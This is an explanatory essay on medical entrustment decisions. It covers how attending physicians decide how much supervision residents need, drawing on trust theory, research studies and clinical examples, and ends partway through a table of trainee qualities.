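# How supervising physicians decide to trust trainees with unsupervised work

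## What it means to trust a trainee with unsupervised work

Doctors learn much of their work by treating patients under an attending, a fully qualified physician who supervises trainees and is responsible for the patient. The trainee is a resident, someone who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty such as pediatrics or surgery. Programs count the time in postgraduate years, so a first-year resident is a PGY1 (also called an intern) and a fifth-year resident is a PGY5. Over those years residents do more and more alone, and each time somebody has to decide whether they may. Researchers call this an entrustment decision, meaning a decision to let a trainee do a task at a stated level of supervision.

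Supervisors make some of these decisions at night, over the phone. *Balancing Supervision and Independence in Residency Training* (Buchanan and Michelfelder, 2015) gives a fictional example. Chad, a first-year emergency medicine resident, is on a night shift when a mother brings in her four-year-old daughter with a high fever and ear pain. He gives ibuprofen, starts antibiotics and keeps the girl under observation. Over the next couple of hours she seems to get worse, and he starts to worry about meningitis, which he could only rule out with a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine to draw off fluid). He hesitates to call the attending, Dr. Gardner, because it is late and he doesn't want to look incapable of deciding for himself, but eventually he does. Dr. Gardner listens to his summary, says it is most likely an ordinary ear infection, and tells him to wait and watch, without coming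 in herself.

Dr. Gardner could not see the child. She had only a first-year doctor's summary, her knowledge that most cases like this turn out to be simple, and whatever impression of Chad she had formed before that night. She discounted his worry about the diagnosis but relied heavily on him, since "wait and watch" only works if the person watching can tell when a child is getting worse and will call again. Attending psychiatrists describe a similar dependence in *Click to consult*, an interview study of remote assessment in emergency departments. They find a remote assessment useful for deciding on an involuntary admission when they trust the resident's interviewing and judgment, but harder and less reliable when they don't.

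Chad did not call again. An hour later, after briefly reviewing the procedure, he did the lumbar puncture himself with a nurse helping. Nothing went wrong and the test was negative. Buchanan and Michelfelder fault both doctors. They say Chad breached trust by doing an invasive procedure unsupervised and against the attending's advice. Dr. Gardner, they say, could have told him to call back if his doubts persisted, or offered to come in, examine the girl and supervise the procedure if it seemed warranted. They add that if the test had been positive, Dr. Gardner should have considered giving him more authority, while still talking to him about overstepping. That is a little awkward, because Chad would have had the same information and done the same thing whatever the result. Supervisors do learn from how cases turn out, but one outcome is weak evidence about whether a trainee deserved the trust.

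Leaving a senior resident in charge overnight is fairly common. *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* describes the program at the University of Toronto, where no attending is in the hospital overnight and a senior resident has final responsibility for the internal medicine patients, with attendings available by phone. Huda, Faden and Goldszmidt (2017), in *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, studied the same job at two Ontario teaching centers. Each site receives 15 to 20 patients per night, most with disorders of several organ systems.

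Chad stands out for being so junior. Buchanan and Michelfelder note that the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programs, wants the most supervision for first-year residents, usually from a faculty member who is physically present. Upstate Medical University's rules keep senior trainees on site around the clock for first-year residents. The university also lists situations in which residents must notify a supervisor, so that the decision to call does not depend on a tired resident's assessment of his own ability.

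### Five levels of supervision

Whether Chad may do a lumbar puncture alone is a narrower question than whether he is a good resident. Educators address the narrower question with the entrustable professional activity, or EPA, a unit of clinical work that a program can hand over once it judges the trainee ready. EPAs are not limited to procedures. The examples that the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate (2016) gives in *Entrustment as Assessment* include lumbar puncture in a child and chairing a family meeting in rehabilitation medicine. For each EPA, supervisors judge which of five levels the trainee is ready for. The right-hand column below applies the scale to Chad's case.

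| Level | What the trainee may do | Where the supervisor is | Lumbar puncture in a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Doing the task | Chad watches Dr. Gardner do it |
| 2 | Do the whole task under direct supervision | In the room, able to take over | Chad does it while she stands beside him |
| 3 | Do the task under indirect supervision | Outside the room but quickly available | Chad does it while she sees another patient nearby |
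| 4 | Do the task without supervision | Not available at short notice; hears about it later | Chad does it at night and reports in the morning |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | In the background | Chad teaches next year's PGY1 |

On this scale, Chad acted at level 4 on a task for which nobody had granted him that level. The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests, including for night call. Educators usually count advice by telephone as part of level 3, yet Huda and colleagues class the overnight senior resident's job as level 4 because no supervisor is on site. Both readings are defensible, since an attending on the phone can correct a plan but can't physically step in.

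Readiness also varies between tasks. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* gives the share of graduating pediatric residents who had reached the level for unsupervised practice on each of 17 EPAs. The share was 98% for newborn care, 77% for resuscitating and stabilizing a patient, and only 53% for behavioral and mental health, although many of these residents were about to see children with all of these needs.

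An ad hoc entrustment decision is one a supervisor makes on the spot, for one task, one patient and one trainee. A summative entrustment decision is a program's formal ruling that a trainee may do a type of task with less supervision from now on. The program usually makes this decision through a committee that reviews each resident's record.

Dr. Gardner's decision was ad hoc, as are the great majority of those that supervisors make in a working day, often without noticing. Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, give a daytime example. A senior medical student is to take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough, and the physician must decide whether to be in the room or just hear the student's account afterwards. If the patient were instead a 49-year-old man who also had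 chest pain, the physician might well want to go in, even though the student is just as capable.

### How entrusting differs from grading

An entrustment decision allows a trainee to do work they have yet to do, without supervision and possibly at three in the morning, and a patient can be harmed if the judgment is wrong. A grade describes work the trainee has already done. A wrong grade may be unfair to the trainee or too generous, but it does not by itself put patients at risk.

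ten Cate (2006), in *Trust, competence, and the supervisor's role in postgraduate training*, makes the difference vivid by asking the reader to be the attending on call. Two residents are on the night shift. One got an A in the examinations of knowledge and practical skill, the other a B, and each now faces a critical acute problem. Do the marks tell you which of them you can leave alone? Not by themselves, in his view. Doing the work well takes more than being able to do it, and he names willingness to apply one's competence as one of the things that ordinary tests miss. In the later article he adds integrity, reliability and humility to ability as conditions for trust, a list with a long history in trust theory.

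He also argues there that entrustment gives the trainee both a right and a duty. Unlike a student who gets an A in anatomy, a resident who has passed an EPA is then expected to do the work, and this changes how it feels to ask for help. *Residents' Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training* follows residents past that point, when they must decide for themselves whether they need supervision. Some found the new autonomy unsettling, and several felt they had to justify asking for supervision in fairly straightforward situations. This is a troubling side effect, because entrustment depends on residents asking for help when they need it.

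Trainees' skill is related to how far supervisors trust them. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* compared clinical teachers' ratings of medical students' skill with their judgments of how much supervision the students needed. Students trusted to work under indirect supervision mostly had skill ratings between "approaching competent" and "competent", while those trusted to work without supervision mostly had ratings between "approaching advanced" and "advanced". The two judgments matched more closely for tasks that students did often, such as taking a history. Some of the match may come from teachers basing both judgments on a single impression of the student, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

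The main difference between the two kinds of judgment is the patient's position. An attending can draw on months of experience with a resident. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* that patients have neither that information nor much choice, so they have to trust that the program has done its job. Programs sometimes fail to do it. At workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked 329 clinical educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. Many remembered doing so. This was an informal poll of people who attend such events, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that educators sometimes sign off trainees they don't fully trust.

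### Trusting too early and trusting too late

ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, describe two ways for a supervisor to go wrong. Careless trust endangers patients, and trust held back too long may hamper the trainee's progress toward working alone.

The standard example of trust given too early is the case of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old who died in 1984 under the care of unsupervised first- and second-year residents. Her death led to rules on residents' hours and supervision. The case is less clear evidence than its fame suggests, because the official proceedings produced conflicting accounts of why she died. The common view today is that two drugs interacted. Numbers are also scarce. According to slides on the website of ACOI, an American college of internists, inadequate supervision was behind 54% of the claims in a review of cases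 from five malpractice firms. That figure is second-hand, and malpractice files only contain cases in which somebody alleged harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often unsupervised residents cause harm.

Early trust can be risky for the doctors too. A supervisor in *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* explained being cautious by saying that "it is my name and my career at stake". Residents may also dislike the freedom. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how supervision affects trainees, describes the "minimalist" supervisor who allows almost total autonomy and leaves trainees overwhelmed, fearful and worried that nobody will recognize their limitations. The Canadian physician Lynfa Stroud recalls in *Pause for Thought . . . Autonomy, Safety and #MedEd* that her chief resident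 told her the loneliest place in the world is 3am with a very sick ward patient.

The same review describes the opposite type, the micromanager, whose trainees take less part in the work, lose motivation and end up badly prepared for independent practice. Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021), in *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, heard something similar from 21 pediatric residents at one institution. Each resident recalled one situation from the first year in which a more senior resident had trusted them too little, one with about the right amount of trust and one with too much. Residents who thought they deserved more trust than they got often felt micromanaged and detached from their patients. These are recollections from a small group, and residents who felt undertrusted may not have been.

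*Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* opens with the fact that residents begin independent practice the day they graduate. If supervisors have not gradually reduced their oversight by then, it ends all at once, and new doctors treat their first unsupervised patient without ever having worked alone.

The harm from trusting a resident too early is easier to see than the harm from withholding trust too long. A resident trusted too early can harm a patient that same night, with the attending's name on the chart. The harm from overly sheltered training falls on patients years later, perhaps in another city, and nobody traces it back. An attending who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean toward withholding trust, even where that does more damage overall.

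Whether it does more damage is an open question. In *Graded autonomy in medical education*, Halpern and Detsky (2014) argued that American regulators had gradually dismantled the tradition of giving trainees independence in steps, without evidence that patients benefited. They cited a critical care study in which outcomes were no better with attendings in the hospital overnight than with residents who could phone a supervisor. That counts against the idea that more supervision is always safer, though the study covered only one setting and did not test residents who had no one to call. Halpern and Detsky also wanted researchers to follow the later patients of doctors who had trained under different rules. Such studies could show how large the hidden error is.

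### What supervisors say and what they do

Researchers have studied entrustment with interviews, questionnaires, ward observation, experiments and hospital records. These studies differ mainly in whether they collect the reasons supervisors give or record what supervisors did.

In *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010) collected reasons behind these decisions. They surveyed attending and resident anesthetists at the university hospital in Utrecht in 2008 about when an attending should entrust residents with each of six critical tasks, then conducted structured interviews. Jeanne Farnan and her co-workers at the University of Chicago focused more on particular events, interviewing residents and attendings within a week of their last on-call night about good and bad supervision.

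Work of this kind is the only way to learn what attendings think they are looking for, but people don't have full access to their own reasons, and the way a researcher asks can change the answer. *Block versus Longitudinal Scheduling of Emergency Medicine Residents' Rotation* includes an example from a pediatric emergency department. In response to an open question about how they decide which patients a resident may see, 71% of the attendings said that they don't decide. The department's protocol sends the resident to the next sickest patient who has waited longest, so the choice depended on logistics rather than trust. But when given a checklist of factors in the same decision, more than two-thirds ticked the resident's ability and their own familiarity with the resident.

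Even an accurate account of trust may not predict how supervisors behave. Supervisors in *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents* said that on a busy day they might stay out of the room even when they thought it would be a good idea to go in. An observer who saw the resident working alone might have assumed that the supervisor trusted the resident.

Records of what happened, by contrast, don't show why an attending left a resident to work alone. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* measures how long residents worked on a patient independently at three urban hospitals in Taiwan. Patients whose resident had 30 to 120 minutes alone were no more likely to die within seven days or return within 72 hours than those whose resident had under 30. Beyond 120 minutes, return visits and costs were higher. The data come from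 real decisions about patients and don't depend on attendings' memories or explanations. But attendings gave less independence early in the academic year, and less with the most and least urgent patients, so the groups differed from the start. A resident may also have spent two hours alone because the attending trusted her, or because the attending was busy with a sicker patient.

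## Trust theory and its medical versions

Most entrustment researchers start from the same theory, which treats trust as an attitude and leaving someone to work alone as an act that may have causes other than trust.

The theory comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* in 1995, when many American firms were setting up self-directed teams whose managers could no longer watch everyone's work. They define trust as being willing to make yourself vulnerable to what someone else does. You expect that person to do something that matters to you, and you are willing to depend on it whether or not you can monitor or control them.

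### From perception to risk and back

In the model, trust starts with how the truster sees the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task in question, so a company may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster for reasons beyond self-interest. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so consistent selfishness does not count.

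Mayer and colleagues use the example of a would-be mentor to show that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. An honest, very capable manager may have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes to the manager. A well-meaning manager without ability could damage the junior's career while trying to help. A serious lack of any of the three can undermine trust, though they leave open how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

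Trust also depends on the truster's propensity to trust, meaning a general readiness to trust people. This propensity matters most before the truster knows anything about the person, and afterwards it can strengthen the effect of the three perceptions.

The truster then weighs this trust against the perceived risk, which covers what is at stake and how likely things are to go wrong for reasons unrelated to the person being trusted. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the truster acts. A physician can therefore let a student see the young woman with a cough by herself but go in for the older man with chest pain, while thinking equally well of the student each time. Trust and risk have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the comparison.

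Finally, the outcome changes how the truster sees the other person. When a resident handles a night badly, her attending may conclude that she didn't know what to do, didn't care enough, or wasn't honest about what she did. More teaching might fix a lack of knowledge, but it would do little about dishonesty. Mayer and colleagues also expect the importance of each quality to change over time. Integrity should matter most early on, since other people can supply some evidence of it, and benevolence should matter more as the two deal with each other directly.

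### How the model fares in ordinary workplaces

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooled results from 132 independent samples of adults in work settings. Their measure of risk-taking included choices such as delegating an important task, sharing information openly or not monitoring someone. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect relationship, and a minus sign means that one variable goes down as the other goes up.

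| | Trust | Risk-taking | Doing one's own job well | Helping beyond the job | Harmful behavior at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | .67 | .38 | .18 | .28 | −.19 |
| Perceived benevolence | .63 | .32 | .19 | .23 | −.27 |
| Perceived integrity | .62 | .38 | .14 | .22 | −.27 |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .15 | .14 | .16 | −.28 |
| Trust itself | – | .42 | .33 | .27 | −.33 |

The three perceived qualities predict trust well, risk-taking moderately, and job performance more weakly. The performance measured is the truster's own. Colquitt and colleagues reason that people who trust those around them can focus on their work instead of watching others. So the table doesn't show whether trusted workers perform better, which is what an attending would like to know about a resident.

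Trust accounts for only about 18% of the variation in risk-taking (.42 squared). Other influences, such as a crowded waiting room, could explain much of the rest.

When Colquitt and colleagues analyzed the predictors together, ability had the largest separate link with trust (.39), followed by benevolence (.26) and integrity (.15). They also found that perceived ability and integrity predicted risk-taking even after they controlled for trust. This conflicts with the original model, in which these perceptions influence risk-taking only through trust.

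The three qualities are also hard to separate in practice. They correlate with one another at .62 to .68, so someone who rates a colleague as capable will usually also rate that colleague as honest and caring. Gin and colleagues report something similar for patients, whose questionnaire answers about trust in their doctors seem to reflect one overall judgment. Perhaps capable people do tend to be caring, but raters may also form a general opinion and then rate each quality to match it.

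These numbers apply only loosely to hospitals. Colquitt and colleagues compared trust in leaders with trust in coworkers and had no separate category for trust in subordinates, which is the kind an attending has in a resident. Who is being trusted could matter, since perceived integrity correlated .67 with trust in leaders but only .13 with trust in coworkers (the second figure comes from four samples). Many of the underlying studies also measured everything at one time and from the same people, which can inflate correlations and can't show what caused what.

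### Fitting the model to medicine

Medical researchers had meanwhile collected a long list of factors that influence supervisors' trust. In *Understanding trust as an essential element of trainee supervision and learning*, Hauer, Ten Cate and colleagues (2013) sorted them into five groups: the supervisor, the trainee, the relationship between them, the task and the context. Such a list doesn't explain how the factors work together. Holzhausen and colleagues tried to explain this in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* by fitting the five groups into Mayer's sequence.

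Medical versions of Mayer's trust theory keep ability, benevolence, integrity and propensity to trust, and add the relationship and the supervisor's past experience with the trainee. Together these produce an intention to entrust. The supervisor then weighs the risk, which depends on the task and on circumstances such as the time of day and who is around to help, and decides how closely to supervise. In Mayer's version the truster either takes the risk or doesn't, but an attending has options in between, such as staying nearby or asking to hear the plan before the resident acts.

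Holzhausen and colleagues apply the steps to taking a patient's history. The supervisor first asks whether the trainee might confuse or upset the patient or miss something important, and whether the trainee's report would be good enough to act on. The supervisor then asks how complex and urgent the case is, and whether the trainee has seen enough cases like it. That last question is about the trainee's ability, although it belongs to the step about risk. The two steps probably overlap in practice.

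Holzhausen and colleagues also borrow an idea from research on military command teams, where people who trust each other may say very little in a close-knit team with a well-defined task but talk a great deal in a mixed team with a messy one. Likewise, they suggest, supervision in an intensive care unit that residents staff overnight may depend less on who the resident is than supervision in a daytime clinic does. A researcher who counts how often attendings check on residents would therefore need to compare similar settings.

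Gin and colleagues made larger changes in their 2024 chapter. They replace Mayer's three qualities with five drawn from research on medical trainees (agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility). They also change whom benevolence is for. In Mayer's model it is goodwill toward the truster, but a trainee's goodwill has to be toward the patient first. Goodwill toward the supervisor can conflict with this, as when a resident lets a tired attending sleep while a patient gets worse.

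In this account, the trainee also judges the supervisor. A resident who takes on a task alone risks not getting help when she needs it, so she considers whether the attending is credible, able to support her and well-disposed toward her, and she may decline the responsibility. If both agree, the intention to trust becomes a decision about the level of supervision, and the resident then works with a patient. The result affects how each approaches the next case.

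### What changes when the supervisor can step in

Gin and colleagues see a supervisor's trust as different from ordinary trust mainly because the supervisor can intervene during the work. They contrast this with a shorter, more recent version of Mayer's definition, which describes trusting someone "who cannot be monitored or controlled". The contrast is weaker with the 1995 wording, which allows for trust in someone the truster could monitor. But neither wording covers cases where the truster can take the task back halfway through.

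An attending at home can step in only if she knows something is wrong, and usually the resident has to tell her. This is why Gin and colleagues make humility part of a trainee's trustworthiness. By humility they mean mainly knowing one's limits, but also being willing to ask for help and to learn from mistakes and other people. Committee members who decide whether trainees advance seem to agree. Schumacher, Michelson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 of them in the United States for *Making prospective entrustment decisions* and found that the foundation of their decisions was whether trainees knew their limits and sought help.

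A resident's ability to recognize when she needs help can matter more than a small difference in skill. Suppose one resident handles 95 of every 100 night admissions well and never calls about the other five. Another handles only 90 well, but she recognizes eight of the ten she can't manage and phones the attending in time. If the attending can handle those eight, two of the second resident's patients go without the help they need, compared with five of the first's, so an attending who looked only at ability would choose the wrong resident.

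The example only works if a phone call can still fix the problem. Gin and colleagues list how far mistakes in a task can be corrected as one factor in the decision. An attending can change a poor choice of antibiotic the next morning, but she can't undo an injury from a badly placed needle, so ability should count for more in a procedure like that. Calling about everything doesn't solve this, because the attending might as well be there and the resident learns little about working alone.

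Whether a resident calls the attending also depends on how she expects the attending to respond. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who predictably punishes anyone who brings bad news, so employees keep it to themselves. Chad, the first-year resident in the meningitis case, hesitated to phone because he didn't want to look incapable. What looks like humility in a trainee may partly result from how the attending treats residents who call.

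Rules that require residents to call in certain situations, like those at Upstate Medical University, avoid some of this, but they also make it harder for the attending to judge the resident. Mayer and colleagues point out that under strong controls, people may see good behavior as compliance rather than a sign of trustworthiness. A required call protects the patient but is weak evidence that the resident would have known to make it without the rule.

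### Presumptive, initial and grounded trust

Supervisors often have to decide whether to trust a trainee before they know them, so ten Cate and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust by the evidence behind them. Presumptive trust rests on credentials alone, initial trust on first impressions, and grounded trust on experience working with the trainee over time. Grounded trust isn't necessarily higher than the other two, because an attending who has worked with a resident for six months may have good reason to trust her less than he did on the first day.

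*Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* (Cianciolo and Kegg, 2013) describes a made-up case that passes through all three stages, although it doesn't use these terms. An emergency physician is responsible for a 65-year-old man with abdominal pain. He is supervising a second-year orthopedics resident who is on a rotation in the emergency department. They have never worked together, so at this point he can only go by her year and specialty. His presumptive trust is low because he has regretted giving autonomy to residents from other specialties.

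He asks his colleagues about her. They say she seems professional, but they worry about how she handles patients who don't have a diagnosis yet. Their remarks give him the beginnings of initial trust, and his own first impression would add to it. He decides to see the patient himself much sooner, and more thoroughly, than he would with a resident he knew or one trained in emergency medicine. This seems reasonable given how little he knows.

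The resident improves over the rotation. The attending should now move to grounded trust, but he keeps supervising her as closely as before and lets her make few decisions. She comes to believe that nothing she does will convince him. She does well enough to pass and stops trying to get more out of the rotation, and he gets a reputation for disliking either teaching or residents from other specialties.

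Mayer's feedback loop helps explain how this attending got stuck. In the model, a truster learns from the outcomes of risks he has taken, and this attending has taken hardly any. He could learn a good deal about the trainee's skill by watching her with patients, but not what she does when nobody is there, including whether she would call. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes have to make themselves vulnerable first, in something like blind faith, to find out how the other person treats that vulnerability. An attending can find out more safely, for example by leaving the trainee alone with a simple case and checking afterwards.

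### Trusting and betting

If an attending estimates the chance that a resident will do well and weighs it against the harm if she doesn't, how does this differ from placing a bet? Mayer and colleagues partly address this question with the example of a farmer who plants crops. They say he takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to.

Gin and colleagues argue that trust requires more than Mayer's definition. For a risk to count as trust, the supervisor must also believe the trainee is trustworthy and have a trusting relationship with her. An investor who buys shares in a company he distrusts, hoping to profit anyway, meets Mayer's definition because he depends on another party, but he is making a bet. Gin and colleagues single out benevolence as the mark of trust, because someone making a bet can assess ability and integrity just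 as well.

This test doesn't quite work. An investor may care a lot about whether a company's founder means well, but only because it helps predict what the founder will do. And presumptive trust, which the same chapter counts as a kind of trust, looks much like a bet, because an attending who relies on a stranger's credentials has no relationship with her and knows nothing else about her.

Trusting a resident differs from betting on a horse because the way an attending treats a resident can affect how she behaves. If she expects support, she is more likely to admit that she is out of her depth, which makes it safer to leave her unsupervised. If she feels that the attending is waiting for her to fail, she may hide the problem. An attending who only estimates how likely she is to do well therefore overlooks his own effect on that likelihood.

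### What the models leave out

Govaerts (2017) commented on the 2017 model in the same journal issue, in *Trust, entrustment decisions and a few things we shouldn’t forget*. She points out that a decision to entrust is only as good as the supervisor's assessment of the trainee, which the model covers only implicitly. She doesn't think long experience as a doctor or supervisor is enough to make someone good at assessing trainees. Supervisors need sustained practice with coaching and feedback, which a one-off workshop won't provide.

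Govaerts's other objections concern the hospital where the supervisor and trainee work. Where doctors prize independence and the service has to run efficiently, watching a trainee at work can seem intrusive or a waste of time. Organizational psychologists usually see trust as a substitute for control that saves the effort of monitoring. A busy hospital could welcome entrustment for that reason and end up observing its trainees less. Govaerts also finds psychological safety missing. This means an environment in which people dare to ask questions and admit errors, which a resident needs when deciding whether to phone at night.

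The 2024 chapter partly answers the last objection by including the trainee's trust in the supervisor and mentioning psychological safety. It gives less attention to the supervisor's skill as an assessor. Its list of supervisor characteristics includes experience, accountability and the ability to give support, but not accuracy in judging trainees. This is a serious gap, because a supervisor can follow every step of the model and still trust the wrong resident.

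Cianciolo and Kegg addressed accuracy more directly in 2013. They distinguish direct evidence (what the supervisor has seen the trainee do) from indirect evidence, such as case presentations, colleagues' opinions and the year of training. In their account, good decisions rely more on direct evidence and less on the supervisor's own personality. They also describe three styles of responding to doubts about a trainee, which Kegg had seen among emergency physicians: the "loner" takes over, the "director" leaves the trainee only the simple decisions, and the "teacher" uses questions to draw attention to what the trainee missed. A supervisor may use more than one style.

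One article proposes a half-hour exercise to improve supervisors' judgment. A supervisor reads about a resident, rates her readiness, watches a video of her working, and then rates her again and chooses how closely to supervise. The difference between the two ratings would show how much her performance changed the supervisor's mind. The design is neat, but the article gives no results.

### What researchers have tested in clinics

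The individual factors have the most support. When Holzhausen and colleagues wrote, researchers had already asked supervisors about them in focus groups, surveys that sought expert consensus, and interviews about filmed cases. Holzhausen's group proposed the sequence from intention through perceived risk to a level of supervision, but said that it still needed testing and that nobody yet knew how strong the various effects were. They suggested experiments that change one thing about a trainee and measure how much physicians' willingness to trust changes.

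Seven years later, Gin and colleagues still report that most of the evidence concerns the trainee and the task. They ask for more studies of the supervisor, the relationship, the context and what makes trainees trust their supervisors. The new parts of their model, including the trainee's acceptance of trust, are therefore supported by less evidence than the parts about the trainee's qualities.

Even the better-supported parts rest largely on supervisors' own explanations, which Holzhausen and colleagues warn may favor whatever is easiest to put into words. It is easier for a supervisor to say "she knows her limits" than "I was in a good mood", which may be part of why the trainee's qualities look so important.

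## Interviews and observation on the qualities supervisors look for

Supervisors' explanations are more useful if the researcher has also watched them work. In *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008) observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours and briefly interviewed 65 of them. They then held 36 longer interviews, in which they showed short filmed scenes to bring out influences that doctors don't usually notice in themselves. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from what they see and hear instead of testing a list they drew up beforehand.

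When supervisors judged whether they could trust a trainee to work independently, they considered four qualities: knowledge and skill, discernment of limits, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. For example, when a resident admits a patient with pneumonia at ten in the evening, the attending wants to know whether she can choose the right antibiotic and whether she would call if the patient became too sick for her to manage. The attending also wants to know whether she really listened to the chest she describes, and whether she will check the patient's oxygen again at midnight, as she said she would.

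Supervising physicians depend most heavily on a trainee's truthfulness, because they use the trainee's reports to judge everything else. If a trainee makes up normal findings for a chest examination, their skill with a stethoscope doesn't help the patient.

### What an attending hears in a case presentation

An attending often has to judge all this from a few minutes of talk. Much of that talk is a case presentation, in which the trainee describes the patient's complaint, history, examination and test results, then says what she thinks is wrong and what she wants to do. Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors relied on cues in trainees' language to decide whom they could trust.

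Suppose a resident presents a woman with chest pain. The resident says early on that the pain is worse on breathing in and that one calf is swollen. Both details point to a blood clot in the lung, and because she has put them together, the attending can tell that she thought of one. Another resident reports the same details in the order the patient mentioned them, so the swollen calf comes up after a childhood operation. He may have thought of a clot too, but the attending can't tell. If the first resident adds that she forgot to ask about recent travel, the attending also learns something about her truthfulness. Her conscientiousness is harder to judge. Although exact times and numbers suggest that she checked, she could give them without checking.

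Attendings also ask questions to find out more. *Questioning Competence* (2007), an analysis of 26 recorded case presentations in emergency medicine, sorts these questions into those that clarify the case for the attending, those that probe the trainee's understanding, and those that challenge an assumption. A question like "Which leg?" mostly helps the attending picture the patient, while one like "Why isn't this a clot?" tests the resident. Attendings assessed competence with challenging questions and probing questions about the case.

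These cues can mislead because presenting is a skill of its own, and trainees learn it partly to satisfy the person listening. Lingard, Schryer and colleagues (2003), in *‘Talking the talk’*, observed 16 case presentations on pediatric rounds and interviewed the students and their teachers. The students aimed to get through a presentation without questions. A student who manages this may have thought of everything, or may have learned which details to leave out. The attending hasn't seen the patient, so he can't easily tell which. A good doctor can also present badly, for example because she is nervous or working in her second language.

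Moore, Bain-Donohue and colleagues (2021), in *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*, tested how far supervisors can rely on the way a report sounds. Medical students in rural Australia examined patients and reported to their supervisors. Before seeing the patient, each supervisor scored how confident they were that the report was accurate. Afterwards, they scored how well it matched the patient. The table covers the 114 reports with complete scores.

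| Supervisor's confidence before seeing the patient | Report fully accurate | Report less than fully accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 63 | 4 |
| Less than full | 27 | 20 |

When supervisors had full confidence, the report was fully accurate 94% of the time, compared with 79% for all reports. When they had doubts, the report was still fully accurate 57% of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that some of these students lacked confidence or were poorly organized. A supervisor who judges a report by its delivery will therefore rarely be misled by a smooth one, at least in this group, but will often doubt a hesitant student whose report is accurate.

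Results may well be worse elsewhere. The same supervisor gave both scores, so the first may have influenced the second. Most of the supervisors already knew the students, who had spent a year practicing these reports with frequent feedback. An attending who takes a night call from an unfamiliar trainee has much less information for judging her. Even a perfectly accurate report shows only that the trainee has understood the patient so far, not that she can manage the next six hours alone.

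Moore and colleagues also had supervisors score whether a report raised any safety issues. Of the 23 reports in the second-highest category for accuracy, 11 still got the top score for safety. A student can get details wrong and still recognize that a patient is sick and needs a doctor soon. That recognition may matter more than the details to an attending deciding whether to stay at home.

### Asking for help can raise or lower trust

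One clinician told Kennedy and colleagues about trusting a trainee because he came and asked when he didn't know something. In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) used the same 216 hours of observation and 36 long interviews to study when trainees ask for support. Trainees, however, thought that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. So they built a case for why the question was important, made a plan before asking, chose whom to ask and waited for a good moment.

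Making a plan first is good practice. Saving up requests is riskier, because the patient may get worse in the meantime. The attending also can't tell whether a resident who rarely calls needs little help or is waiting for a better time.

Trainees have some reason for this caution. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, a supervisor in Saudi Arabia recalled a fourth-year resident who asked a simple question about treatment. The supervisor thought it was a question for a second-year and began to hesitate about trusting him. But supervisors in the same study also saw overconfidence as a warning sign, so a resident who hid a gap in his knowledge might have done no better if supervisors had found out.

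Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021), in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, describe a senior resident on a Canadian internal medicine ward who couldn't identify the disease behind a set of laboratory results and asked the attending. The attending noticed the gap in knowledge but thought slightly better of the resident for recognizing that the pattern was abnormal and needed attention.

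Both residents asked for help and showed that they didn't know something. The difference seems to be whether the supervisor expected a resident at that stage to know it. A request for help shows good discernment of limits, one of Kennedy's four dimensions, but if the question is basic enough, it also shows poor knowledge, which is another. The resident has to guess beforehand which of these the attending will notice.

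Supervisors may also trust a trainee less for not mentioning difficulties. A Dutch family doctor in *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship* said that trust depends partly on how openly a trainee talks about past cases, and was wary of one who reported only successes. This doctor could also hear from patients and the practice assistant, unlike an attending who learns what happened overnight only from the resident.

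### The five A RICH qualities

After Kennedy, other researchers made their own lists, which ranged from three qualities to 24. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, ten Cate and Chen (2020) tried to combine these lists, reducing them to five qualities called A RICH after their initials. Gin and colleagues later used these five in their model. The clinical examples below are illustrations.

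| Quality | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Being proactive about the work, the team, safety and one's own development, even outside one's strict duties | A resident sees a patient's blood pressure drifting down and goes to check on him, though nobody asked her to |
| Reliability | Conscientious, consistent and predictable behavior that comes from a sense of responsibility | She promised to follow up a blood test at midnight, and does so on busy nights as well as quiet ones |
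| Integrity | Truthfulness, goodwill and putting the patient's interests first | When the attending asks whether she examined the patient's back, she says that she didn't |
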